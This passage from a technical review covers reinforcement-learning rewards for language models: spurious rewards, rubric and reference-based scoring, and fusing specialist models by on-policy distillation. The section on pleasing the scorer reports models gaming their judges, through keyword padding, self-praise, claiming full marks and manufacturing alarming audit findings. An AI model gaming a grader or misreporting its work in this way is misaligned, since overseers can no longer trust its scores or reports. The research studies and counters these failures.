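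*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) tested this more directly by training the same pretraining checkpoint in two ways. Reinforcement learning alone raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When SFT on the same questions came first, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but did little for pass@k at larger k. The researchers suspect that the model had already learned to solve those questions during SFT and so had less left to discover. When reinforcement learning improves a pretrained model, the gain may therefore include skills that SFT would also have produced.

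Yue and colleagues also began their mathematics experiments with pretrained models, so the starting point does not fully explain the difference in results. But they used far more attempts, and Yin and colleagues' pretrained model might have caught up if given more than 32. At k = 32, the mathematics-trained model led by only five problems out of 90. On the 2026 exam alone, the pretrained model led by 36.7% to 30.0%.

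### What proofs of open problems add

A model that proves a previously unproved theorem cannot have copied the proof from its training text. If the pretrained version of the model would almost never find the proof in a few hundred attempts, repeated sampling on that scale can't explain the result either.

However, such a proof does not show how much RLVR contributed, because the model's pretraining, other training, search time and any human guidance could also have mattered.

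The distinction between adding skills and bringing them out is also less clear for long proofs. If a proof has 1,000 steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it in about 0.004% of attempts, and has only about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises its reliability on each step to 99.99%, it completes the proof about 90% of the time. Both sides could therefore be right, because the model could already do every step before training but had almost no chance of completing the whole proof.

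### Training with random and wrong rewards

If training mainly brings out existing skills, the rewards might not need to be accurate. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with several kinds of reward, most of them deliberately poor. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earned a reward | Change on MATH-500 |
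|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| A chosen wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (random rewards) | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | +13.8 |

Much of the gain came from a behaviour the model already had. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it had no way to run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% of the time without it. Training with the poor rewards raised the share of solutions with code to about 90% or more. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same opening lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

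Random rewards should raise an answer's probability as often as they lower it. Shao and colleagues suggest that GRPO's limit on each update upsets this balance. With a 20% limit, a token with a probability of 0.90 has an upper limit of 1.08, which it can never reach, so the limit never stops increases. It does stop decreases once the probability falls to 0.72. This favours whatever the model already tends to write. When the researchers removed the limit, random rewards no longer produced consistent gains.

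Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test problems in pretraining. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each problem's text, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete only 3.8%. On newly generated arithmetic problems, *Reasoning or Memorization?* found steady improvement only with correct rewards. Training with those rewards also raised the model's score above its original best-of-16 score, which is some evidence that the model gained more than resampling could provide. The review also describes work that finds the effect of GRPO's limit too small to matter and points to the strength of the starting model instead.

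Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that contamination can't be the whole explanation. They trained checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B on synthetic arithmetic problems with correct or random rewards:

| Point in the model's development | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Early in pretraining | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| End of pretraining | +79.5 | +4.3 |
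| Shortly after, on more specialised text | not given here | +26.8 |

Correct rewards also worked at the last of these stages. The average for random rewards came mostly from four of eight runs, which reached 59% to 77.5%. The effect was unstable across 12 checkpoints from that stage, where the average change under random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three.

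In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. With random rewards, the best of 32 runs raised the model's score from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. Picking the best run requires knowing the answers, so 68.5% exaggerates what a developer could expect. But neither the questions nor the rewards could have taught the model any arithmetic in that run.

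Partly wrong rewards are closer to what developers face. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that results mostly held up with as many as 30% of the reference answers wrong. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even when 70% were wrong, but Llama models got worse once 50% were wrong, and so did Qwen models on graph problems. Accurate rewards therefore seem to matter more when pretraining has prepared a model less well for the subject.

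### What this means for claims of transfer

When RLVR raises a model's score in another subject, the model may have applied something it learned from the correct answers, or the training may have brought out a habit that random rewards would also have strengthened. Researchers could check by training another copy of the model on the same prompts with random rewards. If both copies improve equally in the other subject, the gain is still useful, but it does not come from what the verifier rewarded.

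The choice of model matters too. Random rewards did little for the Llama and OLMo models that Shao and colleagues tested, and sometimes made them worse. In the February 2026 revision of their abstract, they warn that Qwen models can show large gains without "genuine capability improvements". Many of the transfer experiments in mathematics, code and puzzles used Qwen models. When Stojanovski and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Llama model similarly on generated problems, the Qwen model improved far more on competition mathematics, as one would expect if pretraining had given it more skills for the training to bring out.

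Correct rewards still mattered in Shao and colleagues' experiments, even for Qwen. With correct rewards, the model used more code at first, then less as its reasoning in ordinary language became more accurate, so it was probably learning more than a preference for Python. Correct rewards also kept a clear advantage on the 2025 AIME, whose questions were newer than the models' training data. On that test, the other rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

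All these experiments used checkable tasks, and calculating pass@k requires a way to recognise a correct answer. A programmer can run 256 attempts through a test suite and keep one that passes, but someone who needs a eulogy can't easily sort through 256 drafts. Training that makes good answers more frequent is therefore especially valuable on judged tasks, even if the model could already write such answers occasionally. Testing the conversation of a model trained on mathematics with random rewards would help show whether mathematics training makes good answers more frequent by teaching better reasoning or merely by getting a pretrained model to finish its answers.

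## Training directly on judged tasks

Developers who want better essays or medical advice can build a reward for the judged task itself and train on that, rather than rely on transfer from mathematics. The established method is to score chat responses with a reward model. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, this improved conversation far more than mathematics training did. Newer methods give the scorer something specific to compare a response with, such as a reference answer, a list of criteria or an example response. They extend reinforcement learning to many tasks that a simple program cannot mark, but they are open to reward hacking.

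### Comparing free-form answers with a reference

Many questions outside mathematics have a correct answer that can be worded in many ways. Suppose the reference answer to a legal question is "the limitation period had expired" and a model writes "the claim came too late". A program that compares the words would mark the model's answer wrong. A model verifier takes the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and checks whether the two answers mean the same thing.

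Su, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, found that rule-based verifiers suit surprisingly few tasks, even in structured subjects, and that results can get worse as developers add free-form data from more fields. They replaced the rules with a 7B language model that gives a soft reward:

reward = the verifier's probability that the answer is correct, given the reference

An answer that the verifier rates as 80% likely to be correct earns a reward of 0.8. A 7B model trained with this verifier beat the far larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct by 8.6%, and the gains extended to seven benchmarks unlike the training data. People did not need to mark the answers, because strong language models given a reference answer mostly agreed with human evaluators.

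The General-Reasoner models also learned from a model verifier, using questions in many subjects. But this approach still depends on short answers, and Jiang and colleagues point out that such studies used reference answers of about ten words. Model verifiers extend RLVR to more subjects, but General-Reasoner-4B's low score on AlpacaEval 2 suggests that they improve conversation much less than chat training does.

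### Training on the likelihood of the reference answer

A model verifier takes up memory during training, and the model being trained can learn to write answers that the verifier wrongly accepts. *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces VeriFree, a method that removes the verifier. The model writes out its reasoning, and the training program then calculates how likely the model is to give the reference answer next. Reasoning that makes the reference answer more likely gets a higher reward.

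This reward follows from the ordinary one. Let x be the question, z the reasoning, y the model's answer and y* the reference, and let π stand for the model's probabilities. If an answer earns 1 for matching the reference and 0 otherwise, the expected reward after reasoning z is:

Σ π(y | x, z) × [1 if y = y*, otherwise 0] = π(y* | x, z)

The sum runs over every answer the model might give. If some reasoning leads to the reference answer 40% of the time, a verifier would return 1 on 40% of attempts and 0 on the rest. VeriFree gives that reasoning a reward of 0.4 every time, which is the same on average but less noisy. The averages match exactly only if a single wording counts as correct.

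Differentiating the expected reward gives the direction of the update, averaged over the sampled reasoning:

π(y* | x, z) × [∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(y* | x, z)]

The term ∇ log π(z | x) makes the reasoning more likely, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The term ∇ log π(y* | x, z) makes the model more likely to write the reference answer after that reasoning, as in SFT. Both terms have more weight when the reasoning already made the reference answer likely.

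VeriFree used less computing power than verifier-based training and matched or beat it on mathematics tests and three broad exams (MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SuperGPQA), all of which have answer keys.

The method is harder to apply to long responses, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 90%, a five-token answer has a probability of 59%, but a 300-token answer has one of about two in a hundred trillion. A good essay may also share few sentences with the reference.

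### Scoring a response against a rubric

A rubric splits a judgement about quality into smaller questions that a language model can answer with yes or no. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the idea to Constitutional AI, an earlier method that applied one fixed set of principles to every task. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes writing a separate rubric for each question. A language model reads the question and an ideal response, then writes the criteria and gives each one a weight. It also puts each criterion in one of four categories:

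- **Essential:** critical facts or safety checks, whose omission invalidates the response
- **Important:** key reasoning or completeness
- **Optional:** style or extra depth
- **Pitfall:** common mistakes or omissions

During training, a judge model decides whether a response meets each criterion. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a common way to combine the verdicts:

reward = Σ wₖ sₖ / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise.

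Suppose someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for back pain. The model writes four responses, and the judge checks each against four criteria:

| Criterion | Category | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns of serious bleeding | Essential | 4 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Suggests asking a pharmacist about a safer painkiller | Important | 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
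| Avoids claiming that food removes the risk | Pitfall | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is brief | Optional | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | | | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The mean reward is 0.65, so GRPO without division by the standard deviation gives the four responses advantages of +0.35, +0.05, −0.05 and −0.35. The model learns from differences between partly good responses, which a single right-or-wrong mark would not record.

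The example also shows that the weights can determine which response earns more. Response C leaves out the warning that could prevent serious harm, yet it earns almost as much as B, and it would earn more if the suggestion of a safer painkiller had a weight of 5 instead of 3. A weighted average therefore doesn't enforce the rule that missing an essential point invalidates a response. A developer could enforce it by setting the reward to zero whenever a response fails an essential criterion.

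Rubrics can also complement verifiers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which rewarding closed questions with a verifier and open-ended ones with rubrics worked better than using either reward alone. Other researchers use rubrics in mathematics to penalise faulty steps that happen to lead to a correct answer.

### Rewards drawn from example responses

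Jiang and colleagues' method avoids using a judge during training. They call it RLVRR, for reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards. Before training begins, a language model prepares each prompt in three steps:

1. It lists the key points that a good response must cover.
2. For each key point, it picks keywords from up to three reference responses. The keywords make up about 15% of a reference.
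3. It writes short Python programs that check features of style, such as length and formatting, and gives each check a weight.

During training, ordinary programs calculate a content score and a style score, and the reward is their average. The content score compares the order of the keywords in the response with their order in the reference. For each key point, it is:

longest common subsequence / length of the longer keyword list

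The longest common subsequence is the longest series of keywords that appears in both texts in the same order, though other words may come between them. If the reference mentions fever, rest and fluids, and the response mentions rest, fever and fluids, the longest series has two keywords and each list has three, so the score is 2/3. If the response instead repeats "fever, rest, fluids" four times, the longest series has three keywords but the response's list has 12, so the score is 3/12.

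Jiang and colleagues compared this reward with several others on the same 10,000 chat prompts. The table shows the average on their five open-ended benchmarks for two pretrained Qwen2.5 models:

| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Random rewards | 11.0 | 12.6 |
| SFT on the references | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| Likelihood of the reference | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Rubrics | 28.3 | 37.2 |
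| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 |

The random rewards barely helped these Qwen models, although random rewards had sharply raised Qwen models' mathematics scores in Shao and colleagues' experiments. Reinforcement learning therefore needed a useful reward to produce large gains in conversation. But imitating the references produced most of the improvement without any reinforcement learning, and the likelihood, rubric and reward-model methods finished within 1.3 points of one another.

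RLVRR had a similar lead over the reward model when training started from models that Alibaba had already tuned to answer users. It raised the 3B instruct version's score from 29.3 to 36.4, compared with 33.7 for the reward model, and the 7B version's from 41.0 to 46.4, compared with 44.5. Preparing the data for RLVRR cost about $21. Each training step took less than 1% longer than with random rewards, compared with about 8% longer for the reward model.

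Some of this advantage may come from the style of the references. GPT-4o-mini wrote them, and a related model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged at least one of the benchmarks. When Llama-3-70B-Instruct prepared the references and checks instead, the 3B pretrained model averaged 28.9, almost the same as with the reward model. The method can therefore teach a model to write like good examples, but how well it works depends on which model wrote the examples.

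### When a model learns to please the scorer

Jiang and colleagues also tested a simpler reward, replacing the ordered comparison with the share of keywords that appeared anywhere in the response. The 3B model learned to pad its responses to include as many keywords as possible, and its average fell from 31.1 to 17.8. Removing the content score gave an average of 18.1, so the keyword score was no better than having none. On Arena-Hard, the padded responses won 8.5% of comparisons, down from 35.3%.

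*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the problem as an equation:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias in a judge's score comes from features that raise the score without making the response better, such as length, flattery or self-praise. Reward hacking occurs when training increases this bias instead of true quality. Noise matters less, because it raises the score about as often as it lowers it.

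True quality can't be measured directly during training, so *Rubric Dropout* describes estimating it with a stronger judge from a different model family. This judge and the training judge both grade the model on unfamiliar tasks every 20 steps. If the training judge's average score rises from 60 to 80 while the stronger judge's rises from 55 to 58, the gap grows from 5 to 22 points, which suggests that most of the apparent progress is reward hacking. A fixed difference between the judges would not widen the gap. The stronger judge can still be wrong, and this test would miss a fault that both judges come to reward equally.

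Models can exploit a judge by praising their own answers. Bhaskar and colleagues saw self-praise increase after chat training, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* cites a study in which models added long evaluations of their own work to fool rubric verifiers. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, a toy project, Zhong (2026) let a 2B Qwen model grade its own answers in 60 training runs. The runs produced very different behaviour, but in one the model learned to say that its answer was complete and deserved full marks.

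Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- **Extra criteria.** The study of models' self-evaluations proposed rubric criteria that penalise such tricks.
- **Several scorers.** Averaging reward models can reduce the influence of any one model's faults.
- **A changing rubric.** *Rubric Dropout* proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria at every step, so that the model never trains on exactly the same rubric twice.
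- **Better rubrics.** *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes finding and repairing defects in the rubrics before training starts.

Comparing two responses can also be safer than scoring one at a time. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When they scored each investigation separately, the model learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established, so they had a judge compare two investigations of the same target instead. They also made half the training cases harmless, because otherwise the model accused too many harmless targets.

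With both changes, Haiku scored 72.7 for the quality of its audits, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and it very rarely raised false alarms. Its realism score also rose from 4.6 to 14.0, although the researchers had not optimised realism separately. The trained model also did well on harder targets in a different test setup, so what it learned transferred somewhat within this kind of judged work.

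A model can learn tricks like padding by trial and error, without aiming to please its grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a test for this aim in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They trained copies of a model from different stages of RLVR on invented documents about what the grader likes and what someone else, such as the user, likes. They then measured whom each copy tried to please. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect the original study reported. Both experiments concerned checkable rewards, so they don't show what long training with a model judge would do.

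### Beneficial behaviour that transfers between fields

Training on judged tasks can improve results in other fields. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI chose 15 beneficial traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A language model wrote difficult conversations that tested these traits in 12 fields, such as health, law and engineering, and each conversation had its own grading criteria. In one example, a user preparing a blog post asks whether a medical study the assistant cited earlier is real. A good response withdraws the claim and gives only evidence the user can check.

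The team trained one model on 95% standard reinforcement-learning data and 5% trait conversations. A baseline model started from the same point and used the same amount of computing power, but trained only on the standard data. On new conversations designed to test the traits, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 and the baseline 0.406. The researchers then used independently built tests of deception, reward hacking, medical advice and related behaviour:

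| Training conversations | Tests | Number improved | Mean change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 fields | All 53 independent tests | 44 | +9.1 |
| All 12 fields | The 16 tests that used real user data | 14 | +3.6 |
| Health only | 19 tests outside health | 17 | +11.3 |

Of the 44 improvements, 30 were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, as were three of the declines. After health-only training, the score for avoiding cheating on a test of impossible programming tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. A model trained on trait conversations without any health or science also improved on medical and mental-health tests.

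The gains depended on the reward. The model improved significantly on seven of ten representative tests with the trait rewards, but on none when Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the choice of prompts had more effect than the choice of reward. But their two rewards both measured some form of answer quality, while Jagadeesh and colleagues changed which behaviour counted as good.

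Part of the improvement came with more refusals. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% in everyday chat, compared with 1.5%. But in cases where neither model refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. The smaller gain on real user data suggests that the artificial tests somewhat overstate the benefit.

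The trait-trained model also did better on some checkable tasks. Its score rose from 71.5% to 76.2% on GPQA and from 23.4% to 30.5% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic software engineering. Like the gains from chat training in earlier experiments, these may reflect transfer from judged tasks to checkable ones. However, the reported margins of error cover variation between test samples, not between training runs, so repeating the training could give a different result.

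These findings concern a model's tendencies more than its abilities. Not cheating on a programming test and withdrawing a false medical claim both depend on honesty, and Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that many of their tests share such underlying traits with the training data. The base model may already have been able to behave honestly, with the reward making it do so more often. The findings therefore don't establish that teaching a model to write good medical advice would improve its legal arguments.

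### A replication on open models

OpenAI did not release its training data or environments, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026) built their own for *Beneficial Trait RL*. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, for 100 steps of GRPO, with 32 prompts per step and 16 answers per prompt. As in OpenAI's main results, the model improved on general alignment tests and on trait tests in fields the trait training did not cover, and it became more resistant to prompts that told it to play a harmful character.

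The effects were much weaker on two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their synthetic conversations weren't good enough to improve these models, and that newer models have less room for improvement. Their result supports the claim that beneficial behaviour can transfer between fields. But the only clear success outside OpenAI's own experiment was on another OpenAI model, so something in how the company trains its models might also have helped.

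### Why judged performance is no longer evidence of transfer

Good writing or medical advice from a released reasoning model could come from transfer or from direct training on writing and medicine. Companies clearly do train directly on judged tasks. Jagadeesh and colleagues note in a summary of their study that OpenAI uses health data throughout training. DeepSeek trained R1 with a preference-based reward. A high score on a judged test therefore doesn't show that skills from mathematics and code transferred, unless the developer has disclosed enough to rule out direct training.

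Outside observers can miss the effect of a small amount of judged data. In OpenAI's experiment, the trait conversations made up only 5% of the training mix but raised the average across 53 tests by nine points. Someone who knew only that the model had trained mostly on standard data could easily have credited the gain to that data.

Readers also can't reliably tell from the name of a training method whether a model was trained on open-ended tasks. Su and colleagues describe their model verifier as a form of RLVR, and Jiang and colleagues call their rewards "verifiable" although they train on ordinary chat prompts. A developer could accurately say that all its model's rewards were verifiable even if the model had practised open-ended writing throughout.

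## How laboratories train specialists and fuse them into one model

A company that trains directly on mathematics, programming, office work and conversation still has to combine those skills in the one model it releases. In 2026, several developers of open models adopted the same solution. They make copies of one model, train each copy by reinforcement learning in a single field, and then train a final model to behave like the specialist in each field. The specialists do better in their own fields than a model trained on everything at once, but in an experiment by researchers at Xiaomi the difference was only about one to two and a half points.

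### Why developers train the fields separately

The simpler option is mixed training, in which one reinforcement-learning run includes tasks from every field. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a 550-billion-parameter model, explains that as the number of fields grows, each supplies fewer of the samples in each update, which weakens its training signal, and the fields become harder to balance. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes the same difficulty with balance. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on Xiaomi's 309-billion-parameter model, describes a "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill makes others worse.

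Separate training is also easier to organise. Each team can choose the rewards and settings that suit its field, and a failed run sets back only one specialist. Tasks in different fields also take very different amounts of time. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA allowed up to two hours for each attempt at a software, search or command-line task, whereas a program can check a maths answer almost at once.

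However, *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a company cannot deploy a collection of specialists as a single model. Each specialist is a whole model, unlike the "experts" in a mixture-of-experts model, which are small parts of one network. Developers therefore need a way to fuse the specialists.

### Multi-teacher on-policy distillation

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, give a detailed account of the method that Xiaomi used, multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). It works as follows:

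1. The developer trains a pretrained model by SFT on examples from every field. This produces the shared starting model.
2. The developer copies the starting model once per field and trains each copy by reinforcement learning. The mathematics copy learns from an answer key, for example, and the software copy from running tests. These copies are the specialists, and they do not change after this step.
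3. Another copy of the starting model becomes the student. It receives prompts from all the fields and writes its own answers.
4. The training program sends each answer to the specialist for that field. The specialist does not write an answer of its own. It reads the student's answer and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token.
5. Training makes the student more likely to write the tokens that the specialist rated higher than the student did, and less likely to write those it rated lower.

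The last three steps repeat until the student behaves much like each specialist in that specialist's field.

A developer could instead collect the specialists' answers and train the student to imitate them by SFT. The student would then see only the specialists' work and get no practice at continuing after its own mistakes. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes fusing twelve specialists into one model, gives this as the main reason for having the student write the answers.

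### How the specialist grades each token

At every position in an answer, the student's probabilities should come to match the specialist's. Ma and colleagues measure the mismatch with the reverse KL divergence:

reverse KL = Σ S(v) × log [S(v) / T(v)]

Here S(v) and T(v) are the probabilities that the student and the specialist give to token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. "Reverse" means the average uses the student's probabilities instead of the specialist's.

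The simplest version of MOPD uses only the token that the student actually wrote, and gives it this advantage:

advantage = log T(written token) − log S(written token)

Suppose the student has just finished a line of algebra, and only three tokens could come next:

| Next token | Student | Specialist | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Check" | 0.20 | 0.60 | +1.10 |
| "Therefore" | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.30 |
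| "Next" | 0.30 | 0.35 | +0.15 |

If the student writes "Check", the advantage is log(0.6/0.2), or +1.10, and training makes that token more likely in this position. If it writes "Therefore", the advantage is log(0.05/0.5), or −2.30, and training makes that token less likely. The average of the three advantages, weighted by the student's probabilities, is −0.89, which is the negative of the reverse KL. Training on tokens sampled from the student therefore reduces the mismatch on average. When the two models assign the same probabilities, every advantage is zero.

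This feedback is more detailed than the reward in GRPO, which treats every token in an answer alike. MOPD can make a sound step more likely while making the mistake after it less likely. The student also needs to write only one answer per prompt, because MOPD doesn't calculate a group mean.

The method doesn't need a verifier during fusion either, so it works the same way for a conversation specialist trained with a reward model as for a mathematics specialist. But the specialist's probabilities don't measure whether an answer is correct, and the student can copy the specialist's mistakes. In the default version for MiMo-V2-Flash, Xiaomi added a second term to the advantage from an ordinary outcome reward, such as a verifier's.

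### Results at two sizes

Ma and colleagues compared MOPD with other ways of combining skills in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters. They trained specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. To put the fields on one scale, they calculated a normalised score for each:

normalised score = (method's accuracy − starting accuracy) / (specialist's accuracy − starting accuracy)

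A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting model, and a score of 1 means the method matched the specialist. In the table, the mathematics score is the average for the 2025 and 2026 AIME, and the instruction-following score is the average for IFBench and IFEval. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs.

| Method | Mathematics | Instruction following | SWE-bench Verified | Normalised score |
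|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0 | 63.4 | 35.8 | 0 |
| Three separate specialists | 59.2 | 87.0 | 51.2 | 1 |
| MOPD | 58.4 | 85.9 | 50.4 | 0.937 |
| Mixed training | 58.2 | 84.8 | 48.8 | 0.882 |
| Adding task vectors | 56.7 | 87.0 | 48.8 | 0.857 |
| SFT on specialists' answers | 57.5 | 87.2 | 45.8 | 0.824 |
| One field after another | 55.2 | 86.5 | 47.8 | 0.775 |
| Averaging the weights | 53.7 | 71.3 | 39.6 | 0.328 |

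A task vector is the difference between a specialist's weights and those of the model it started from. Adding the task vectors to the starting model combines the specialists without further training.

MOPD had the best overall score, but it led mixed training by only 0.2 points in mathematics, 1.1 in instruction following and 1.6 in software engineering. The software engineering gap is eight of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the researchers ran that test only once. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites another team's comparison in which well-tuned imitation of the specialists' answers did as well as MOPD.

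Ma and colleagues also found that MOPD needed far fewer samples. It reached the specialists' level after about 25,000 samples in instruction following and 30,000 in software engineering, while mixed training needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each field to come close. But these counts exclude the 150,000 or more answers each specialist had already trained on, so they do not show that the whole process takes less training.

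In a second round, the researchers trained new mathematics and instruction-following specialists from the fused model, then distilled them back into it. This raised the normalised score from 0.937 to 0.986.

Xiaomi also used MOPD on the much larger MiMo-V2-Flash. The table combines results from the paper and the technical report. BrowseComp tests web research.

| Test | Before fusion | Best teacher | After fusion |
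|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| IFBench | 55.4 | 68.9 | 66.7 |
| BrowseComp | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | starting model | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | starting model | 86.2 |

The fused model matched or came close to its specialists in mathematics, programming and instruction following. On BrowseComp it gained less than a third of its specialist's advantage. On Arena-Hard, its score rose by 4.1 points on hard prompts and fell by 3.9 on creative writing, although the method should have kept both scores about level because the best available teacher was the starting model itself. The paper's own table of MiMo-V2-Flash results leaves out BrowseComp and both Arena-Hard tests, which makes the fusion look more complete than it was.

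### Why a specialist should share the student's origin

A stronger mathematics model can be a worse teacher than a specialist copy of the student. When Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger and stronger model, the student's mathematics average fell to 48.6, below the 50.0 it had started with.

The outside model's probabilities were too different from the student's. At the start of training, the reverse KL per token was about 0.19, compared with 0.04 for the specialist that shared the student's origin. The outside model would rarely have produced much of the student's text, so most of the feedback was negative. This discouraged the student's usual tokens without helping it learn how to solve the problems, and its answers became less varied.

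A second version of the method, which compares the specialist's 64 most likely tokens at each position, did even worse with the outside model. Training broke down after about 18 steps, and mathematics scores fell below 1%. With the original specialist, this version scored 0.909 overall, slightly below the simpler version. The experiment tried only one outside model in one field, so the result may not hold for others.

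NVIDIA had a milder form of this problem with Nemotron 3 Ultra. It had developed the student and the specialists in parallel and trained many of the specialists on their own SFT data. Fusing them directly worked poorly, so NVIDIA first gave the student a brief round of SFT on data similar to the specialists'. In the next table, GDPVal tests office work such as preparing reports and spreadsheets, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) consists of expert-level questions.

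| Test | Student before | Fused without warm-up | Fused with warm-up | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPVal | 28.9 | 35.3 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| BrowseComp | 31.0 | 33.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| HLE | 25.6 | 26.3 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

The warm-up made a large difference to office work and web research. The student and its specialists therefore do not strictly need to start from the same checkpoint if the student can first learn to write text similar to theirs. For the later Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA avoided most of the problem by starting nearly all the specialists from the student's checkpoint.

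The warm-up did little for HLE. NVIDIA's developers suggest that the reasoning specialist had gained abilities from a large amount of extra SFT that the student hadn't received. A specialist can only grade what the student writes, so it can't teach a line of reasoning that the student almost never tries. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) describes a similar limit in synthetic tests on four models. The student's accuracy rose from near zero to above 95% when the specialist had learned a new procedure, but never exceeded about 30% when the specialist had learned new facts. Nothing in the student's own attempts indicated which of several plausible digits was right.

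### How the released recipes differ

DeepSeek, Xiaomi and NVIDIA all use on-policy distillation, but at different points in training and with different ways of comparing tokens:

| Model | Specialists | Tokens compared | Place of fusion in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Several, for reasoning, agents and safety | The one written | After separate reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten | Whole vocabulary | Replaces mixed reinforcement learning |
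| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Three earlier versions of the model | The one written | Midway through a sequence of fields |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | More than ten | The one written | Two rounds after mixed reinforcement learning |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | Six | The one written | Two stages after mixed reinforcement learning |

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the clearest break with mixed training, because DeepSeek entirely replaced the mixed reinforcement-learning stage it had used for V3.2 with distillation. DeepSeek trained each specialist with supervised fine-tuning on data from its own field, then with GRPO. It also trained separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning, using different length penalties and limits, so the released model has three modes, ranging from quick answers to very long deliberation.

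NVIDIA kept the mixed training stage for Nemotron 3 Ultra and used it to produce the student model, so the specialists had to add only what that stage had missed. After the first fusion, NVIDIA trained more specialists from the fused model and fused again. In fields without a specialist, a frozen copy of the student acted as the teacher, which discouraged the model from changing in those fields.

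The companies disagree about how many tokens to compare. DeepSeek's researchers found that judging only the written token gives noisy updates and often makes training unstable, so they compare the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Storing probabilities for more than 100,000 tokens from more than ten specialists would take too much memory, so they store each specialist's last internal state and recompute the probabilities when needed. NVIDIA's developers tried comparing many tokens for Nemotron 3 Ultra but found no benefit and got worse results on some agent tasks. They suspect that a specialist's full set of probabilities is unreliable when the student has written something the specialist never would. The two companies used different models and specialists, so their results don't settle which method is better in general.

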